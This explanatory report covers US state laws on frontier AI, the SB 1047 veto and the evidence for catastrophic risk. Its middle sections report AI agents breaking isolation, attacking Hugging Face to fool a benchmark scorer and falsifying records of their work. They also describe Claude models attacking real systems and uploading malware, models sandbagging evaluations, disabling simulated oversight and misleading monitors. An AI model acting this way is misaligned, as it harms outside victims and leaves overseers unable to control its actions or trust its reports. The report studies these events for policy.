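# US state regulation of advanced AI and the debate over stronger safety laws

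## What is the argument about, and what can a state do?

Three US states have passed laws to address the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models will cause a catastrophe: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has passed no comparable law. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois, so their laws have influence well beyond their borders. The laws mostly require AI companies to disclose how they manage the risk, but let the companies decide how to manage it. People now disagree about whether that is enough.

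Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, code or other content. Most generative AI products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing to build and can power many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, and the list changes fast. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned, gave eight examples from March 2025. Fourteen months later, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, listed seven models, none of which were among the original eight.

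A developer is the company that builds a model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A deployer is the business or agency that uses it, for example a bank that runs its customer service on someone else's model. (California's statute uses the verb differently: there, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others.)

Most state AI laws regulate how AI is used. Utah requires chatbots in various settings to identify themselves as artificial, and Colorado's legislature passed a duty of care for companies whose systems help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Other laws cover deepfakes or chatbots that act as companions to children. Model size hardly matters for these uses, since a scammer can do plenty of damage with an old, cheap model.

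The dispute is mainly about a second kind of law, which regulates the most capable models themselves and targets catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A law on uses can usually punish people after they do harm. That approach is much harder to defend when the harm is this large, and the developer may be the only party able to prevent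 it.

### Which models count: the compute threshold

A law on frontier models must define which models it covers. California's law uses training computation, or "compute", and applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one addition or multiplication, and the usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation). Sexton compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

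Outsiders can estimate the figure with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six. If the developer goes through the data more than once, the result is multiplied by the number of passes.

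Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model is just over California's threshold. If it were trained on 16 trillion tokens, it would use 0.96 × 10^26 operations and fall just under, though few users would notice much difference.

Sexton counts DeepSeek V4 among the seven frontier models, but the test could miss it by a wide margin. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports that its V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the model uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and only those count under the rule. With about 32 trillion training tokens, the initial training comes to roughly 9.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of California's threshold. California also counts later rounds of training, but these would have to use nearly ten times as many operations as the initial training to bring the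 model over the threshold.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By then, a fixed threshold would cover many models well behind the frontier.

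Compute is only a proxy for danger, and it is becoming a weaker one. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. The estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction in compute each year. At the slowest rate, the training needed for a given ability would fall from 10^26 operations to under 10^25 in a little more than two years. At the fastest, it would fall that far in well under a year. Developers can also stay under a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, or by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses computation that no training threshold counts. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the illustration of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes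 many attempts. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Lawmakers use compute anyway because the alternatives also have problems. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a company can work out its compute before training starts, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to revise both the numbers and the measures over time. California does part of this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, although the decision stays with the Legislature. The European Union went further and let its regulators designate a model below the threshold as risky because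 of what it can do.

California added a second test, which limits the heavier duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and so spares startups and university labs. Revenue is no better a measure of danger than compute, and the Legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### How far a law can go

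State action on these models can range from weak to strong, with voluntary commitments at the weak end. Several leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), a July 2025 survey, found that practice varied from company to company and that no law required anyone to publish a framework. A company could drop such a commitment without legal penalty.

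The next option is a transparency law, which makes developers publish their frameworks and report safety incidents to the state. SB 53 goes slightly further, because a large developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. But the developer writes that framework itself, so it has a good deal of say over how demanding the framework is.

Outside audits address a different weakness, which is that the state otherwise has to take the company's word that it is following the rules. Illinois is the first state to require them, and its law makes developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These audits can catch a developer that breaks the rules, but they cannot do much about rules that are too loose.

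Under mandatory standards, the state decides what counts as safe enough. California's administration proposed such standards on November 18, 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Setting standards takes expertise that a state government may not have, and a bad standard would apply to every company at once.

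Liability lets a company choose its own precautions but makes it pay if harm results. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created new liability for developers whose models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". The prospect of a lawsuit can lead a company to take precautions that no regulator thought to require. Liability works less well against the worst outcomes, where the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

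The strongest measure is the power to stop a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to fully shut down their models. The November 2026 proposals would give the state legal authority to order a shutdown in an emergency, and would let it cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own more capable successors with little or no human input. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

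The order is rough, and bills often combine several of these measures. A disclosure law with heavy fines may change a company's behavior more than a vague standard that nobody enforces.

### What a governor can do

Once a legislature passes a bill, the governor can sign or veto it. The threat of a veto also gives the governor a say in the wording, and in New York much of the bargaining happens after the legislature has voted.

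A New York governor normally has 10 days to act on a bill, not counting Sundays. City & State (2024) explains that the governor has 30 days when a bill carries over into the new year, and that doing nothing in that time is a "pocket veto". The period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, which by custom it does when the governor's office asks. A bill that passes in June can therefore wait until December while the governor and legislature negotiate.

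The result is often a chapter amendment. The governor signs the bill as it passed, with a memo describing agreed changes, and the sponsors promise that the legislature will pass a second bill the following year to make them. The deal is informal and, as far as the watchdog group Reinvent Albany could tell in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), not legally binding. Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that Governor Kathy Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice the rate of her predecessor.

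The changes can be large. One bill would have created a public database of the owners of limited liability companies, but Hochul's office got the public access removed. Reinvent Albany said it would have preferred a veto, so that the public could see what had happened. The bill's sponsor, Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal, preferred the amendment because lawmakers could pursue the rest later. Some advocates doubt that they can, because a cause loses momentum once the press has reported a victory.

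New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, took this route. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, but objected in a memo that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For three months, the signed law covered developers based on their compute spending, while lawyers advised clients on an agreed version that used a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Hochul signed that version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as a substantial overhaul that closely tracks California's law.

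A governor can also act without a bill. An executive order directs the state's own agencies, though it generally cannot create new duties for private companies. On September 18, 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, Newsom ordered two agencies to recommend changes to state law. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed, including the "kill switch". On December 1, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week to prepare agencies for bills that lawmakers had drafted but not passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

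If the legislature is not sitting, the governor can call a special session but cannot make lawmakers pass anything. Newsom, who leaves office in January 2027, said in late November that he wanted legislative leaders to agree first.

States can also influence AI companies through contracts. In March 2026 Newsom ordered work on stricter standards that would apply only to AI companies seeking to sell to the state government. Governors also seek partnerships with these companies. California has signed memorandums of understanding with NVIDIA, Adobe, Google, IBM and Microsoft, according to Manatt's *California Governor Issues EO on AI*. The same governor may regulate a company, buy from it and announce a joint program with it.

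### The parties and the question

Safety advocates want binding rules against catastrophic risk, and many of them see disclosure as a first step. The deregulatory side wants few AI-specific rules, or only federal ones, and fears that state laws will slow the industry and help China. Developers are divided, and in September 2026 several of their leaders endorsed a call to slow down. President Donald Trump dismissed such calls as a "conspiracy" and favors faster development. Governors and state legislators have to decide among these views, usually with less technical knowledge than the companies they regulate.

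They also have to decide while experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are, as Bommasani and colleagues note, while accepting that some could be irreversible. The question is how much a state should require, and when, if harm is uncertain but possibly extreme.

People who agree on almost everything else can disagree about when a state should act. The California proposals of November 2026 would let the state cap automated AI research once that research creates a material risk of catastrophe, and their drafters advised against an immediate cap. AI Special Session's *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* supports the rest of the plan but calls for the cap to take effect now, arguing that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is clear. Waiting would let the state base a cap on better evidence, but officials would have to recognize the danger in time and then move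 faster than legislatures usually do.

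## How strong is the evidence of catastrophic risk?

State laws on frontier models address three main routes to catastrophe: biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the AI. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, because AI agents have already broken into real companies, although nothing close to a catastrophe followed. The evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from tests. The worst forms of loss of control are still a forecast, but events in 2026 have made some of the assumptions behind that forecast easier to believe.

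The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the broadest survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, gave guidance on it. It covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the incidents and most capable models of 2026.

### Biological and chemical weapons

There is no public record of a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack that depended on AI. In 2025, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards after testing raised the possibility that the models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. None of the companies had proof that its models could do this. Anthropic, for example, had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's danger threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show it had.

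The models do well on tests of relevant knowledge. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Solving lab problems on paper is still far from making a weapon, so researchers also run uplift studies, in which one group uses an AI model and another uses only the internet for the same task. Comparing the groups' results helps measure what Bommasani and colleagues call marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already allowed.

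Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small, and their participants may not have resembled real attackers. A later study found that AI without safeguards substantially helped with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies to confirm that result.

Better evidence is hard to get. A realistic study of weapon-making could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, and publishing it could help an attacker. Researchers therefore use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and cannot be sure how well the results apply to real weapon-making. Governments also classify much of what they know.

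Some experts think the danger is overstated because a chatbot cannot supply the equipment and regulated materials an attacker needs, or carry out the difficult procedures. But AI can provide some of the practical know-how that people usually gain only by working in a lab. Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes trained people faster. There are far more novices, but trained people start much closer to success.

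Specialized biology models raise a separate problem. Researchers have used one to generate a substantially modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of the best tools. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These tools generally take much less computation to train than frontier models, so a law with California's compute threshold would miss most of them.

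The forecast is that general-purpose models will become able to guide a novice through most of the process of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Later that year, as a precaution, it began treating some models as if they had reached that level. Models have improved a great deal since, but the published evidence on how much they help real people has not kept up.

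### Cyberattack

Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. They could not say how much AI had increased the number of attacks, since a rise in reports might also reflect better detection.

Tests give a clearer picture of what AI can do without human help. In spring 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to take over a small, weakly defended company network from start to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the 32-step task, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and successfully attacked a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step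 AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The institute then spent five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on December 1. The run counts, times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

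| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". It also agreed with OpenAI that both Astra models had reached "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale of cyber risk.

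Several conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An alert security team might well notice an intruder within 15 hours and shut it out. The results therefore do not measure how often a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time with its safeguards also off, so switching them off cannot by itself explain the improvement.

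A second set of tests had similar results. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60% of them.

Safeguards on released models reduce the risk but do not remove it. In tests with jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, and an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers higher risk, which should catch some of these attackers.

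To cause a catastrophe as California defines it, an attacker would have to do much more than break into a company's network. They might have to shut down a power grid or a hospital system long enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Of these tests, the one on a simulated industrial control system comes closest to that scenario, but it had no real operators trying to restore service. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

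### When AI agents attacked real systems

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had asked them to. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

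OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI must break into a program through one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. Some looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

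These 1,200 agents were a small share of those OpenAI launched, but most of the others never found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although the ones investigators found were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

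Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI chose the dates they would cover and could redact non-public information, and the agreement excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. There was far too much material to read by hand, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The investigators checked its work where they could, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

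Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers seven runs, in each of which a single agent worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. All seven ran with safeguards off, in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

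In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 confused a real company with a fictional target of a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. A search of about 481 million further transcripts found no other case as severe.

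Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the internet as simulated. It revised that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model continued to attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It found no coordination between agents, no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic was judging its own product, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

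Later models behaved better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may be weak evidence of how they would treat a real target.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain this case.

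### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, loss of control has not happened, because the runs ended and the developers still control their models.

Loss of control would require an AI system with the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the chance. Before 2026, the evidence on tendency came largely from contrived experiments. In one, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Such results are hard to interpret because the models were so strongly encouraged to misbehave. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only the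 intended weakness, and hundreds of them ignored that limit.

The evidence about what AI agents can do has also changed. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often could not adapt to obstacles. That finding is now out of date, because OpenAI's agents organized joint projects over several days and repeatedly adapted to obstacles. There is much less evidence that a model could resist a serious effort to shut it down. The survey found signs of this only in laboratories, and the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to complete tests or cheat on them.

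Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and some have scored lower on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of behavior as serious as Mythos 5's. One of its newer monitoring methods would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning would have caused the monitor to misclassify the targets as simulated.

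Many safety advocates worry most that AI will speed up AI research, so that models improve faster than people can test or control them. The most extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, which California has proposed to cap. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says that full automation of AI research could cause an "intelligence explosion". Bengio and colleagues consider a dramatic acceleration plausible by 2030, but think progress could also continue at its current pace or stall for lack of data or energy.

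The 2026 incidents showed that developers can lose track of what their agents are doing, which would matter more if the agents were doing AI research. Kuang reported that the incidents seemed to confirm fears of AI "improving its own capabilities beyond human control", but the agents did not turn themselves into more capable models, so the incidents are not evidence of self-improvement.

Some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible, while others think AI will never have the abilities to cause it or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether the abilities and tendencies of current AI systems would lead to a loss of control.

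### The skeptical case

Skeptics can accept nearly all of these facts and still doubt that they point to catastrophe. The developers had told AI to practice hacking, switched off its safeguards and failed to contain it. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face breach was more a containment failure than a sign of a new kind of attacker. McKerchar thinks that who gets hurt still depends on the security basics of the past three decades.

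The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 runs found three, involving six runs. Some observers suspect that developers benefit from the publicity, because a dangerous model also looks impressive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who mocked the disclosure as a boast, and notes that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting.

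None of the incidents caused mass harm. The known damage consists of stolen data, deleted records and compromised accounts. A catastrophe would require that AI become able to do much greater damage, that it do so unprompted or at someone's direction, and that every defense fail. If each step is uncertain, all three together are less likely than any one of them.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what a model can do from the power it has, which depends on what people connect it to. They favor resilience, which means strengthening the systems that an attack would target, whether or not the attacker uses AI. They disagree with Bengio mostly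 about what to infer from the evidence. Kapoor helped write the 2026 international survey, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it.

Focusing on extreme risks may also divert attention from people whom AI is already harming. Bommasani and colleagues list scams, sexual images made without consent, biased decisions and privacy violations among the harms with clear evidence. They describe the evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control as growing but unclear. The international survey has shifted toward this second group of risks. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to emerging risks and left much of the work on those earlier topics to others.

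### Replies to the skeptics

The incidents began in tests, but Hugging Face and the other victims had not agreed to take part. Running models without safeguards is also routine inside the companies that state laws cover. McKerchar's point about security basics can even support regulation. If ordinary precautions would have prevented the attacks, two of the world's leading developers failed to take them, and a state has reason to want outside checks.

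One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The description of it as a major warning shot is well supported. Whether it will be the last depends on how quickly models improve and whether the next failure is also small enough to recover from, and nobody knows either of those things.

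A lack of mass harm so far is reassuring only if future models resemble past ones. In the UK tests, models went from a first success against a weak network to repeated success against a strong one in less than a year. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policymakers should not have to wait for harm to occur before acting, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. The comparison works reasonably well for biological weapons, because the danger of a pathogen is well understood even if AI's contribution is not, but less well for loss of control, because there is no settled theory of how that would happen.

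Slow adoption is also less of a protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that the company never intended to release, so the harm occurred before there was a product to adopt. The agents also gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Resilience would still help, since better-defended companies would be harder to break into. But it takes years to build and depends on thousands of organizations, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models.

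A state can address both present harms and catastrophic risk. Governor Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children from technology on September 10, 2026, eight days before he ordered work on catastrophic risk. But legislative time and technical staff are limited, so the objection that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms is stronger in a small state than in California.

### The evidence dilemma

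Lawmakers have to decide what to do before these disagreements are settled. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California in June 2025, called this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term they took from the first international survey. If a state acts early, its rules may prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence, it may be unprepared when the harm comes, or too late to prevent it.

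Early rules can also be hard to remove. Companies build their compliance around them, other states copy them, and officials become used to enforcing them. A requirement that every model pass a particular test could remain in force after models had learned to recognize the test. But decisions to postpone safety measures can last just as long. Bommasani and colleagues point to the early internet, where technical choices persist today even though their risks became clear only later.

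Waiting also does not guarantee that the public will learn more. Tobacco companies suppressed research into the harm their products caused, and oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues worry that an AI company may hold evidence the public needs and have reasons not to share it, though they do not accuse AI developers of the same motives. They therefore recommend rules that produce evidence, such as required disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to do this, with government bodies checking what developers disclose.

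Much of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose it, and the outside investigators at OpenAI could cover only the dates the company set and the questions it agreed to. A reporting law could give companies less control over what is disclosed. But information does not prevent harm by itself, and it may arrive too late if AI abilities improve suddenly.

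Whether AI models improve suddenly depends partly on how one measures them. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every completed run, so a state that waited for a partial success on that test would have had no warning. Progress was steadier on Irregular's larger set of challenges, where the share solved rose from 15% to 38%. A state that relies on several tests of varying difficulty is therefore less likely to be surprised.

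The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Researchers can measure hacking ability fairly easily, and the break-ins so far have been small enough to learn from, so a state that waits a few months will probably know more. With biological weapons, legal limits and secrecy restrict what researchers can test and publish, and the first conclusive evidence could be an attack. With loss of control, more capable models may be better at recognizing tests, which could make the evidence less reliable as the danger grows. Waiting for proof is most dangerous with these last two risks, but they are also the ones for which lawmakers know least about what an effective rule would look like.

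## Why did governors who work with AI companies veto or soften safety bills?

Governor Newsom faced the evidence dilemma in September 2024, when lawmakers had much less evidence than they do now. The California Legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have regulated frontier models to prevent catastrophes, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Over the next 15 months, the governors of Virginia, Connecticut and New York also blocked or weakened AI bills. All four governors wanted the technology industry to grow in their states, and some critics doubted their stated reasons.

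### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the extra computing cost more than $10 million.

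Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and build in a way to fully shut it down. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a shutdown clearly enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The public would have received a redacted version, and the attorney general could have requested the full one.

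Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes the model committed with little human oversight, as well as other harms of similar gravity. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

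Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to identify any customer who used enough of it to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

The attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules. If a developer's violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $50 million and $150 million. Courts could also award damages.

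The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. Supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations had registered opposition.

Some senior Democrats also opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics rather than big tech. But the developer duties would have applied to a startup or university only if it spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. Small companies had more reason to worry about indirect effects, such as large developers becoming slower to release models that others could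 build on.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to how the bill chose its targets and how little evidence it rested on, not to state regulation itself. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted while Congress did nothing.

Newsom argued that cost and computation are poor measures of danger. He said a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The evidence on biological tools supports this, since they generally take far less computation than frontier models. A state agency would have updated SB 1047's computation figure every year from 2027, but the bill itself set the $100 million cost test, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheap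 models.

Still, a law that misses small models does not make them more dangerous. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue test that exempts even more developers from the main duties. The threshold alone therefore cannot explain the veto. His objection may still have been sincere, because SB 53's duties are much lighter and a crude threshold matters less when the duties are light.

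Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection makes more sense for a law on hiring or lending software than for one on catastrophic risk, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask the same chatbot that other people use for recipes. The duties also would have applied to the model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to write a new protocol for every use.

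Newsom had a stronger argument about evidence. His veto message called for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI abilities are developing. In 2024 the studies of whether AI helps people make weapons were small and had found little effect, and the break-ins by AI agents did not happen until nearly two years later. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models with an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but there was no agreed way to measure that risk, so a developer might not have learned what the phrase meant until the attorney general sued.

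SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, by requiring tests, audits and incident reports. Newsom pointed to guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still developing. The bill already required developers to consider that guidance, and the state's audit rules had to be consistent with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a fair description of much of the bill, but it would also have banned risky releases.

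Critics had attacked SB 1047 for creating new liability, requiring shutdown capabilities and making cloud companies check their customers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These were some of the most disputed parts of the bill, but Newsom did not object to any of them in his veto message, and he even called for "severe consequences for bad actors". SB 53 still left out all three.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

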